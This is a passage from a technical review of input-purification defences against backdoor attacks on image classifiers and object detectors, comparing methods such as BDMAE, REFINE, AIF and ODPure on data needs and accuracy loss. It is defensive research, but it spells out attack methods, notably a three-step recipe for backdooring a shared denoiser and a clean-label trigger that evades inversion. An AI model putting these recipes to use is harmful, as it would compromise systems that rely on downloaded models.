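*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues that fine-tuning can remove backdoors without any preprocessing. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) finds it less dependable. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, the classifier's features for triggered and clean images were clearly separate, and retraining only the final layer could remove the backdoor. At 1%, the features overlapped and this no longer worked. The attacks on DeepSweep poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images, which may have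 made its fine-tuning stage look more effective than it would be against an attacker who poisoned fewer.

A high poisoning rate does not guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, though. Chen and colleagues also used a 10% poisoning rate, with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning the classifier reduced ASR only from 100% to 91.7%. This suggests that altering the images helped DeepSweep, although the fine-tuning settings may also have differed.

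An earlier defence, *ConFoc* (Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava, 2020), fine-tuned classifiers on clean images and on new versions that kept the shapes but changed the colours and textures. To make each version, it started with random pixels and adjusted them until VGG16, a neural network trained on ImageNet, produced features similar to those of the original. For some versions, the correlations between features also had to match those of a second picture, which supplied the colours and textures. Only the shapes were common to all versions, so the classifier should learn to rely on them.

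This brought ASR below 1% for every attack they tested on traffic signs and faces, and maintained or improved accuracy on both clean and triggered images. Altering the test images too was optional. One trigger was a square on faces, the kind that survived fine-tuning in DeepSweep. The classifiers differed, but the result suggests that the choice of altered training images matters.

### Changing what the labels mean

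REFINE, the defence by Chen and colleagues, adapts the classifier's outputs and leaves its weights unchanged. They argue that removing triggers trades off against accuracy on clean images because the labels keep their meanings.

Knowing the trigger would also avoid the trade-off, but Chen and colleagues consider trigger inversion too unreliable. In their CIFAR-10 tests, BTI-DBF's purifier left an ASR of 5.6% for BadNets patches but 61.5% for a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly into the image. The pattern BTI-DBF recovered for the blended picture looked very different from the real trigger. Xu and colleagues reported an ASR of only 1% for blended noise, so the type of pattern probably explains much of the difference between the two blended results.

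REFINE's autoencoder, a U-Net, learns to alter each image so that the classifier gives it a different label, which a randomly chosen table converts back to the right one. It minimises

−log p(ŷ | f(x)) + λ * L_sup

where f(x) is the altered image, ŷ is the label that the classifier gave the original image, and p is the probability of that label after conversion by the table. Training therefore needs no labels from the defender. The second term, L_sup, is small when altered images of the same class are similar and those of different classes are not. The resulting images contain nothing a person could recognise.

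REFINE kept ASRs below 3%, with a modest drop in clean accuracy of 0.8 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose for only three of the seven attacks and fell by 4.5 points for one of the others, although Chen and colleagues say that it improved.

Clean accuracy also depends on how many images the defender has. For a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, it was 91.2% with the full training set, 83.9% with a fifth of it and, in a separate test, 78.0% with a tenth.

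Without the table, clean accuracy hardly changed, but ASR was between 63% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed labels cause the trade-off. A simpler explanation is that training didn't require the U-Net to change the images. Its training labels were the classifier's own predictions, so it could match them by copying each image, whereas with the table, copying always gives the wrong answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a preprocessor trained to remove triggers would fail with fixed labels.

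The table also makes ASR harder to interpret. Suppose the attacker's target label is "airplane", which the table converts to "cat", and the trigger survives the U-Net. The classifier outputs "airplane", the user gets "cat", and the attack counts as a failure even if the picture shows a ship. A low ASR therefore does not prove that the trigger is gone. Recovered accuracy would settle this, but Chen and colleagues do not report it. They do show that, for BadNets, the classifier's features for clean and triggered images of the same class overlap after the transformation, which suggests that REFINE removed the patch.

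REFINE can also protect a classifier whose weights are hidden, as long as it returns a probability for each class. Chen and colleagues trained a copy to reproduce these probabilities on clean images, then trained the U-Net using the copy. When they applied the U-Net and the table to the original classifier, ASR was at most 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.1 points.

For six of the seven attacks, however, the copy had barely learned the backdoor. Its ASR was at most 4.3% without any defence, and it was more accurate on clean images than the original classifier with REFINE, so a defender could have used the copy instead. The exception was the warping attack, where the copy had an ASR of 99.8%.

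## What clean data and model access does each method need?

Some of the methods covered so far need thousands of clean images and the classifier's gradients, while BDMAE needs neither. The table lists the clean data and model access used in each method's main experiments. For contrast, it also includes DeepSweep, which applies fixed image changes and fine-tunes the classifier.

| Method | Clean images | Labels | Access to weights or gradients | Data used for tuning | Outside pretrained model |
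|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 autoencoder | 60,000 | No | None | No threshold to set | None |
| VIF | 7,000 to 13,904 | Yes | Gradients, while training the filter | Triggered images | None |
| AIF | 7,000 to 13,904 | Yes | Gradients, while training the filter | Triggered images | None |
| BTI-DBF's purifier | About 2,000 to 2,500 | Yes | Features and gradients, while training the purifier | Triggered images | None |
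| Februus | 4,591 to 50,000 | Only for the threshold | Feature maps and gradients, for every test image | Held-out labelled images | None |
| DeepSweep | 10,000 | Yes | Changes the weights | 600 clean and 600 triggered images | None |
| BDMAE | 0 | No | None | Same settings for every task | MAE trained on ImageNet |

Do et al. and Xu et al. tuned their defences on triggered images, which a real defender doesn't have. A defender can copy the published settings but can't check that they suit a new trigger. Februus's threshold can be set without triggered images, because the rule uses only clean accuracy.

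The methods also differ in when they need access to the classifier's gradients. VIF, AIF and BTI-DBF's purifier use gradients only during training, so a defender could train one of these filters on a copy of the classifier and then place the filter in front of a version locked inside a chip. Februus computes a new heat map for every image, so it needs gradients for as long as the system runs.

Labels are probably the easiest requirement to relax. The backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers in the VIF experiments labelled 94% to 95% of clean images correctly, so their predictions could replace most of the true labels. Chen and colleagues trained REFINE on predicted labels, but Do and colleagues used true labels. Predicted labels would be much less accurate on CelebA, where the classifiers are right only about 79% of the time.

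Gradients are harder to replace. A defender could train a copy of a closed classifier on the classifier's outputs, as Chen and colleagues did, but most of their copies barely learned the backdoor. AIF and BTI-DBF search the classifier for triggers, so they would find little in such a copy.

### Training a filter on fewer images

A method may need fewer images than researchers used. Do and colleagues retrained their filters on smaller shares of the 7,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them against the input-aware attack. They kept the total number of training steps the same, so training on fewer images repeated each one more often. Each cell gives the clean accuracy lost in points, the ASR in percent, and how many points BA fell below the original clean accuracy.

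| Training images | VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 7.67 / 3.07 / 12.38 | 5.28 / 5.30 / 11.87 |
| 1,400 | 8.97 / 3.70 / 14.73 | 6.17 / 4.56 / 12.57 |
| 700 | 9.37 / 3.44 / 15.03 | 5.77 / 8.48 / 14.50 |
| 350 | 11.27 / 4.67 / 17.87 | 7.83 / 12.96 / 19.93 |

VIF still stopped most triggers with only 350 images, about 35 per class, although it lost more accuracy. Random flips, crops and rotations during training probably helped by adding variety. AIF was less robust. Its ASR more than doubled, which Do and colleagues call acceptable. The amount of data can't explain why AIF's ASR was almost twice as high with 4,200 images (9.04%) as with 1,400, so a difference of a few points may come from chance in training.

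The number of training steps mattered as much as the number of images. In a second version of the experiment, the filters trained for the usual 600 passes through the data, regardless of its size. With 350 images and 128 images per step, this gives about 1,800 steps, compared with about 33,000 for the full set. VIF then lost 27.80 points of clean accuracy and AIF lost 26.13. Their ASRs were still low, at 5.67% and 4.00%, because an undertrained filter blurs everything, including the trigger. A defender with few images therefore needs to train for many more passes.

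Xu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF with 1% to 9% of the CIFAR-10 training set as clean data, or 500 to 4,500 images. Their defences improved with more data, and they called the results with 1% promising.

These experiments cover only CIFAR-10, and the VIF and AIF experiment covers only one attack. Traffic signs have 43 classes, so 350 images would include only about eight per class and might lack some of the digits or symbols that the filter has to preserve.

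### Training on images of the wrong kind

In all these tests, the clean images came from the same dataset as the test images, but a defender who downloads a classifier may have only roughly similar pictures. The 2017 autoencoder distorted some printed digits beyond recognition. This was useful when the digits were triggers, but the autoencoder could also distort legitimate images that differ from the training set.

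BDMAE needs no task data because it uses an MAE pretrained on more than a million ImageNet photographs. "No clean data" therefore means that the defender doesn't have to supply any. The MAE still depends on those photographs, which may not resemble the images the classifier receives.

Sun and colleagues raise this problem for diffusion models. If the test images differ from the model's training images, for example in resolution, the restored picture may look right overall but have the wrong details. They expect this to affect BDMAE less because it leaves most of the image unchanged. The results partly support this expectation. The ImageNet-trained MAE reduced clean accuracy by only 0.3 points on traffic signs but by about 4 points on faces. It also damaged clean ImageNet photographs, the kind it was trained on, so mismatched data can't be the only cause of the damage.

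When Xu and colleagues ran Februus with a pretrained inpainting network on 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 63–74% to 33–42%, depending on the attack. They did not test the network separately from the heat map, which may have cut out too much of the object for any network to restore.

Mismatched images may be less of a problem for repairing the classifier itself. Sun and colleagues cite a method that removes backdoors by distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. It works with unlabelled images, even ones from a different distribution. This doesn't show that a preprocessor could learn from such images, because a preprocessor must learn to reproduce the images it will later receive, whereas distillation only needs inputs on which to compare two networks.

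### When the defender could repair the classifier instead

VIF, AIF and the BTI-DBF purifier need labelled images and gradients from the classifier. A defender who has both can usually also change the classifier's weights, and could use the same images to remove the backdoor permanently, so that the classifier needs no extra network in front of it.

Xu and colleagues provide the closest comparison because they trained a purifier and fine-tuned the classifier with the same generated triggers and clean images. The table shows averages over the five attacks they ran on all three datasets.

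| Dataset | Clean accuracy lost, fine-tuning (points) | Clean accuracy lost, purifier (points) | ASR, fine-tuning (%) | ASR, purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| GTSRB | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 2.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Fine-tuning preserved more clean accuracy than the purifier in 14 of the 15 cases, and the two approaches stopped about the same share of triggers. A defender who has full access and faces these attacks therefore has little reason to choose the purifier.

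Do and colleagues' comparison is less one-sided. They tested Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) with the same clean images as AIF. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. Each cell below gives the CIFAR-10 results as ASR in percent, then the BA shortfall in points.

| Attack | NAD (repairs the classifier) | AIF (filters the image) |
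|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ (patches) | 35.71 / 41.68 | 2.37 / 9.03 |
| Noise-BI+ (blended noise) | 1.81 / 28.89 | 1.14 / 6.02 |
| Image-BI+ (blended pictures) | 1.63 / 18.92 | 1.96 / 7.10 |
| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 1.81 / 4.75 | 5.30 / 11.87 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.93 / 5.42 | 1.22 / 5.67 |

AIF was much better against patches, and it recovered far more of the true labels for both kinds of blended trigger. NAD was better against sample-specific triggers. It also lost less clean accuracy in every case, and on GTSRB it reduced ASR to almost zero for all five attacks. On MNIST, however, more than 80% of blended triggers still worked after the repair.

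NAD might have done better with different settings. Do and colleagues found that the original NAD paper's learning rate of 0.1 badly damaged the classifier, so they used 0.0001. The lower rate changes the weights less, which may have left more of the backdoor in place.

Other repairs failed more clearly. Do and colleagues pruned neurons that were mostly inactive on clean images, a common way to remove backdoors. Even after pruning had reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10%, ASR was still above 87% for four of the five attacks. When Xu and colleagues tested another repair method, I-BAU, on ImageNet, it left ASR above 95% for four of five attacks.

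A preprocessor can therefore be worthwhile even when the weights are open, especially as a second layer of protection. It would help most if it failed on different triggers than model repair does. The failures of BTI-DBF's two defences don't differ much, because both learn from the same generated triggers.

*Checkerboard* (2026) describes an attack that this approach seems to miss. Its trigger is a dense pattern over the whole image, and the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. With 5% of the clean samples, the share Xu and colleagues used in their main experiments, BTI-DBF generated images that the classifier spread almost evenly across all classes. If BTI-DBF had found the trigger, the classifier would have given most of them the target label. The paper explains that BTI-DBF can't separate the pattern from clean content because the two overlap everywhere. The test measured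 trigger inversion, not the purifier, but there is no particular reason to expect a purifier trained on the wrong triggers to remove the right one.

The case for a preprocessor is much stronger when the defender can't access the classifier's weights and so can't repair it. But only two methods in the table, the 2017 autoencoder and BDMAE, work without the classifier's weights or gradients. The autoencoder needs many suitable images, and it let through most blended and warped images in the CelebA retest. BDMAE handles only local triggers.

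### What if the clean images are poisoned?

All the methods that train on clean images assume that none of those images contains the trigger. Someone who collects images from the same source as the classifier's training data could unknowingly break this assumption.

The risk depends on how much of the training set the attacker poisoned. Suppose a defender takes 2,500 images at random from that set. If the attacker poisoned 10% of it, as in many of these experiments, about 250 of the defender's images would contain the trigger. If the attacker added only 50 poisoned images to 600,000, as in the 2017 face-recognition attack, the expected number of poisoned images in the sample is 0.2, and about four out of five such samples would contain none.

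A plain autoencoder is trained to copy its input, so if its training images contain the trigger, it learns to reproduce the trigger. Labels can make this worse. If a picture of a dog has the trigger and the attacker's label "airplane", the classification term in VIF's loss is small only when the classifier still outputs "airplane" after filtering, which trains VIF to let the trigger through.

Correcting the labels by hand would reverse the effect. With the label changed to "dog", the same term favours outputs in which the trigger no longer works, although the reconstruction term still favours copying the trigger. Checking labels wouldn't help against an attack like *Checkerboard*, whose poisoned images already have the right labels.

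BTI-DBF has a similar weakness. It treats a feature as benign if it helps to predict the labels of clean images. If some of the supposedly clean images contain the trigger and have the attacker's label, the features that respond to the trigger help to predict that label. BTI-DBF could then classify those features as benign and search for the trigger among the wrong ones.

Poisoned held-out images could lead the defender to set Februus's threshold too high. Suppose 3% of the held-out images carry the trigger and the attacker's label. Once Februus removes the trigger from all of them, the model predicts their true labels, and the defender counts these predictions as new mistakes because they don't match the attacker's label. Measured accuracy falls by 3 points, but Doan and colleagues require a loss of less than 2. The defender would then raise the threshold, and Februus would remove less of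 each image.

These points follow from how the methods work, not from experiments, so it is unclear how many poisoned images would disable a defence. BDMAE uses no task data that an attacker could poison, but its user has to trust whoever trained the MAE.

### A backdoor in the restorer

A network that restores images can itself have a backdoor. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied image-to-image networks, which take one picture and output another, such as a less noisy version. In its scenario, an attacker trains such a network and publishes it for others to download, without knowing which classifier will later receive its output.

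One version of the attack makes a denoiser mislead a clean classifier. It relies on a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that causes a classifier to mislabel many different images. The attacker prepares the denoiser in three steps:

1. Compute a perturbation u that fools some available classifier, by adjusting it on one image after another.
2. Choose a faint trigger for the denoiser's input.
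3. Train the denoiser to output a normal clean image when there is no trigger, and a clean image plus u when there is one.

With Y for the noise-free image, X for its noisy version and X' for the noisy version with the trigger, the training loss combines

‖F(X) − Y‖ and ‖F(X') − (Y + u)‖

where F is the denoiser. The final classifier needs no backdoor, because the denoiser adds the pattern that fools it.

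Jiang and colleagues computed u on one ImageNet classifier, ResNet152, and tested the attack on three others. Across five denoiser designs, the attack caused a wrong label on 72% to 86% of triggered images. Causing a particular label would require a different perturbation. On clean images, the classifiers were at most 1.4 points less accurate with a backdoored denoiser than with a normal one, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the backdoor.

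Cleaning the restorer may be difficult. In another version of the attack, the trigger makes the network output an unrelated picture of a bug. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned these networks on a set of clean images 10% the size of the original training set. After 50 passes, the output for triggered images was still almost identical to the bug picture, with a structural similarity of at least 0.998. Compressing the input images harmed normal outputs more than it weakened the attack. Training the downstream classifier to resist adversarial patterns gave some protection but lowered its accuracy by about 2.8%.

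They did not test masked autoencoders or diffusion models, though they cite earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models and GANs. BDMAE takes at most a quarter of the final image from the MAE, so a backdoored MAE could alter less of it than a backdoored denoiser that outputs the entire image. SemPurify takes the entire image from a diffusion model, so a backdoor in that model could alter any part of it.

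A defender can train a restorer on their own images instead of downloading one, but BDMAE's main attraction is that it doesn't require this training. Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders without local images use only trusted sources or other kinds of defence. With BDMAE, that advice applies to the MAE as well as the classifier.

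## How much accuracy do clean images lose, and why?

A preprocessor alters images whether or not they carry a trigger, so it can turn correct predictions into wrong ones. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy backdoored classifiers lost with each method. Each range spans the results for different attacks. DeepSweep, which also retrains the classifier, is included for contrast.

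| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Faces | ImageNet (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder (2022 retest) | 3.6 to 5.4 | 0.2 to 10.7 | 2.3 to 2.8 | – |
| VIF | 6.4 to 8.0 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 3.2 to 4.6 | – |
| AIF | 4.3 to 5.6 | −0.2 to 0.1 | 3.7 to 6.5 | – |
| BTI-DBF's purifier | 2.5 to 5.4 | 2.6 to 3.9 | – | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Februus (original test) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | – |
| BDMAE (Base) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 23.3 |
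| DeepSweep | 4.5 to 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 to 8.5 | – |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy ranged from 83% to 95%. The face tests of Februus, BDMAE and DeepSweep used classifiers that identify people, while those of the first three methods used one that sorts photographs by makeup, smile and open mouth. Doan and colleagues also set Februus's threshold to keep the loss below 2 points. In the later retest with newer heat maps, Februus lost about 10 points on faces with one classifier and at least 30 with another.

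Even on a single dataset, the loss of accuracy depends on the network's design. The 2017 autoencoder by Liu and colleagues lowered the clean accuracy of backdoored MNIST classifiers by 2.36 percentage points on average. The convolutional autoencoders that Do and colleagues trained with the same objective reduced it by at most 0.37 points.

BDMAE's accuracy losses range from some of the smallest in the table to by far the largest. It also has the most detailed published results on clean images, so it is the best method to examine for causes.

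### BDMAE on classifiers without a backdoor

Sun and colleagues ran BDMAE on classifiers without backdoors, using both sizes of masked autoencoder. The table gives accuracy on clean images, in percent.

| Dataset | No defence | BDMAE (Base) | BDMAE (Large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| GTSRB | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.8 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
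| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.7 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

They describe the effect on accuracy as minimal, which is true only of the first two rows. On 100 ImageNet classes, the Base version raised the error rate from 17.3% to 40.7%. Backdoored classifiers lost almost exactly as much accuracy, so the backdoor is not the cause. The loss isn't due to unfamiliar data either, because the MAE was trained on ImageNet photographs.

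Part of the explanation is BDMAE's similarity score, which compares each part of the image with its restoration using SSIM in an 11x11-pixel window. That window covers 12% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.24% of a 224x224 photograph. Sun and colleagues note that in a large photograph the window may contain only background or fine detail, where the restoration can differ greatly from the original. CIFAR-10 images also have little fine detail to get wrong, since BDMAE enlarges them sevenfold before the MAE restores them.

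Grass is a good example. The MAE can draw convincing grass, but the blades will not be in the same places. Suppose the original window has a variance of 0.04 and the restored one 0.03, with the same mean brightness. If light and dark pixels no longer line up, the covariance is about 0, and

SSIM = 0.0009 / (0.07 + 0.0009) = 0.01

The similarity score is then 0.99. Even if hiding the grass never changes the label, the average of the two scores is about 0.5, which is enough for BDMAE to replace the patch.

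The refinement step cannot fix this when many clean patches score highly. Whenever it lowers the scores of the patches it has hidden, it raises those of the other suspicious patches by the same amount.

BDMAE normally raises its thresholds if it would otherwise replace more than a quarter of the image. When Sun and colleagues switched this adjustment off, the Base version's clean accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes dropped from 61.8% to 52.8% for one of the backdoored classifiers. BDMAE must therefore have marked over a quarter of many clean photographs as suspicious.

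These large masks seem to come mainly from the similarity score. In the same experiment, switching the adjustment off with the Large version lowered accuracy by 14.5 points when BDMAE used only the similarity score, but by 0.5 points when it used only the label score.

### Which score does the damage?

The next table compares the two scores across datasets. It gives the clean accuracy of backdoored classifiers in percent, averaged over the triggers.

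| Dataset and MAE | No defence | Similarity only | Label only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Base) | 93.3 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| VGGFace2 (Large) | 95.5 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes (Large) | 84.0 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes (Large) | 82.3 | 69.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 |

On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls by 8 to 9 points with the label score alone and by about 4 points more when the similarity score is added, so the similarity score accounts for only about a third of the total loss. The rest probably comes from photographs in which hiding part of the object changes the label, which makes that part look like a trigger.

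Averaging the two scores works best on CIFAR-10 and faces. An ordinary patch may score highly on one by chance but is less likely to score highly on both, so averaging reduces the chance of mistaking it for a trigger.

The results on faces also show that image size alone doesn't explain the loss. These photographs are 224x224 pixels too, and Sun and colleagues report that their similarity scores are also high, yet the loss is much smaller than on 50 or 100 ImageNet classes. Faces all have the same basic layout, which may make them easier to restore. The number of classes also seems to matter. With the Base version, classifiers without a backdoor lost 8.5 points on 10 ImageNet classes and 22.4 on 50. Adding classes increases the number of similar ones that a slightly wrong restoration could match.

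Clean images also lose less accuracy when the restoration is better. Replacing the Base MAE with the Large one cut the loss nearly in half on all three ImageNet subsets.

### Why triggered images can do better than clean ones

With the Base version on 50 ImageNet classes, backdoored classifiers correctly labelled 70.1% of triggered images but only 61.7% of clean ones. On 100 classes, the figures were 67.9% and 59.0%. It seems odd that adding a trigger makes the final label more accurate.

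A likely reason is that the trigger shifts the mask away from the object. While the trigger is visible, the classifier returns the target label even if the MAE restores the object badly. The label therefore changes mainly when a mask hides the trigger, so the label scores are high around the trigger. In a clean image, the label changes when the MAE restores the object badly, so the scores are high on the object instead.

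In classifiers without a backdoor, a trigger has no special control over the label, so it should not attract the mask. The difference does disappear in these classifiers, which reached 61.4% accuracy on triggered images and 61.8% on clean ones for 50 classes. This supports the explanation, although Sun and colleagues did not measure where the masks fell. Februus also did better on triggered traffic signs than on clean ones, apparently for a similar reason.

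This means that a defence's recovered accuracy can make it look safer for ordinary images than it is.

### Lost detail, invented detail and unfamiliar images

A clean image can get a wrong label after reconstruction for three different reasons.

The first reason is lost detail. On CIFAR-10 classifiers without a backdoor, Do and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 3.34 points with IF and 7.81 with VIF, which adds a penalty on the information in the code. On traffic signs, the losses were 0.12 and 0.18. The same penalty can therefore reduce accuracy substantially on varied photographs but barely affect it on simple, uniform images.

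Second, a generative network may add sharp, plausible detail that was not in the original, as DiffPure did when it altered people's faces. This can be worse than blurring, which removes evidence of who a person is, because a changed nose is evidence that the face belongs to someone else. BDMAE limits the risk by replacing at most a quarter of the image, but that quarter can include most of a small object.

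The third cause is that the classifier was not trained on restored images. In a 2017 experiment by Liu and colleagues, every classifier received identical reconstructions, yet the backdoored ones lost on average 1.36 points more accuracy than the one without a backdoor. Missing or invented detail cannot explain that difference, so the backdoored classifiers must have been more sensitive to the changes introduced by reconstruction.

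DeepSweep showed that retraining can reduce this third kind of loss. Sun and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on images restored by BDMAE, so it is unclear how much of the lost ImageNet accuracy retraining could recover.

### Why object detection needs more exact repairs

An image classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so it can often tolerate blurred edges. An object detector has to find every object, label it and draw a box around it. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adapted input purification to object detection.

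A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual minimum is 0.5.

Suppose a blurred edge shifts a box sideways by 8 pixels. For a 100 × 100 pixel object, the shifted and correct boxes share 92 × 100 = 9,200 pixels and cover 10,800 in total, so the IoU is 0.85. For a 20 × 20 pixel object, they share 12 × 20 = 240 pixels and cover 560, so the IoU is 0.43 and the detection counts as a miss. A classifier might still label both objects correctly.

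Zeng and colleagues tested ZIP, the diffusion-based defence for classifiers, on a backdoored YOLO detector that mislabelled objects when the trigger was present. They used COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms.

Without a defence, mean average precision (mAP) was 52.8% on clean images and 0.4% on triggered ones. ZIP cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 2.8% but raised mAP to only 30.6%. ODPure cut the success rate to 1.5% and raised mAP to 52.0%. The figures after each defence appear to come from triggered images, so they don't directly measure how much accuracy clean images lose. However, ZIP's results show that a defence can disable the trigger and still leave the image too damaged for accurate detection.

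ODPure works in four steps:

1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and artificial snow, at three strengths.
2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model.
3. Run the detector on all 45 copies and group boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position.
4. Discard any group with too few boxes, and keep the most confident box from each of the others.

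The idea is that real objects keep reappearing in about the same place, while the trigger's effects appear only with some types of damage.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They used an attack that makes objects of one class disappear from the detector's output. This attack barely lowers mAP by itself, so a drop after the defence mostly reflects damage to ordinary detections. The table gives mAP in percent for COCO and for VOC, a similar but easier dataset.

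| Version | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.6 | 52.4 |
| Damage and voting, no restoration | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| One restored copy at random, no voting | 69.1 | 45.9 |
| Full ODPure | 76.7 | 54.1 |

Leaving out the restoration lowered the VOC score by 25 points, which fits the argument that detectors need sharp edges. Zeng and colleagues also call the drop on COCO steep, but it was less than 3 points.

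On both datasets, the detector did worse on a single restored copy than on the original image. Voting raised accuracy above that on the original images, probably because combining predictions from many versions of an image improves a detector even without an attack. ODPure's high mAP therefore doesn't show that each restoration was harmless.

The defence is slow, taking about 15 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Its effectiveness also depends on the trigger. After the defence, the attack success rate was 0% to 28% with a checkerboard patch but 24% to 73% with a plain white patch, which has no texture for noise or blur to break up.

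### Filtering-then-Contrasting

A system can avoid turning correct answers into wrong ones by rejecting any image whose label changes after filtering and keeping the original label for the rest. Do and colleagues call this Filtering-then-Contrasting (FtC).

In return, some clean images get no answer because FtC rejects them. The table shows the percentage of clean images that FtC rejected and the percentage of triggered images that it missed. The ranges cover the same five attacks as before.

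| Dataset | Rejected, VIF | Missed, VIF | Rejected, AIF | Missed, AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 to 11.4 | 1.3 to 10.9 | 7.9 to 8.9 | 0.9 to 5.9 |
| GTSRB | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.0 to 12.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 7.9 |
| CelebA | 16.4 to 18.9 | 8.3 to 14.3 | 16.5 to 21.0 | 7.7 to 18.7 |

FtC rejects more clean images than the filter's loss of accuracy would suggest. On CelebA, AIF lowered the accuracy of a classifier without a backdoor by 4.95 points, but FtC rejected 20.24% of the clean images. FtC rejects an image whenever filtering changes its predicted label, even if the new label is right. The loss of accuracy is smaller because the mistakes that filtering corrects offset some of the new ones it causes.

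These two numbers also put an upper limit on how many correct answers FtC discards. Let a be the percentage of images that go from right to wrong after filtering, and b the percentage that go from wrong to right. Then a − b = 4.95, and a + b is at most 20.24, so a is at most 12.6. At least 7.6 of the 20.24 points therefore came from images the classifier had already labelled wrongly. Accuracy on the images FtC accepted must have been at least 83%, compared with about 79% on all images before filtering.

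Rejecting an image makes most sense when the trigger has destroyed too much of the object to restore. VIF alone could rarely repair CIFAR-10 images with 23x23 patches, but FtC with VIF caught 93% of triggered images and rejected 14% of clean ones.

FtC is less useful when the trigger survives the filter, because both labels are then the attacker's and look correct because they match. In the all-target attacks on MNIST, FtC with VIF missed 50% of the patches and 65% of the sample-specific triggers. FtC also doesn't suit systems that always need an answer, such as self-driving cars.

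### When one image in 10,000 carries a trigger

Experiments often use equal numbers of clean and triggered images, but triggers may be rare in practice. The table applies the measured accuracies to a system that receives a million images, 100 of which carry a trigger. "Newly wrong" and "newly right" are net changes compared with no defence.

| Defence and test | Clean images newly wrong | Triggered images newly right | Clean errors per triggered image recovered |
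|---|---|---|---|
| AIF, CIFAR-10, sample-specific triggers | 52,800 | 82 | 640 |
| BDMAE (Base), CIFAR-10, small squares | 8,000 | 90 | 90 |
| BDMAE (Base), ImageNet (100 classes), small squares and icons | 233,000 | 68 | 3,400 |

AIF lowers clean accuracy by 5.28 points, so it causes about 52,800 more errors on the 999,900 clean images. It raises recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images classified correctly, from almost zero to about 83%.

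The last column shows how much more harmful an error on a triggered image must be than an ordinary error for the defence to be worthwhile. For AIF, it must be at least 640 times as harmful. If all errors were equally harmful, AIF would reduce total harm only if more than about 6% of images carried a trigger. For BDMAE on CIFAR-10, that threshold is about 0.9%.

FtC harms clean images differently, by rejecting them, but on a similar scale. With AIF and the same sample-specific triggers, it would reject 94 of the 100 triggered images and about 82,700 clean ones, so only one in 880 rejected images would carry a trigger. A person spending ten seconds on each rejected image would need about 230 hours to check them all.

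This loss of accuracy may still be acceptable, because an attacker can choose when to use the trigger. In an access control system, letting in one spy could be worse than asking hundreds of employees to try again. But in software that sorts holiday photographs, 640 extra wrong labels would be hard to justify to prevent one caused by an attacker. And if the classifier has no backdoor, the user loses accuracy on clean images without any benefit.
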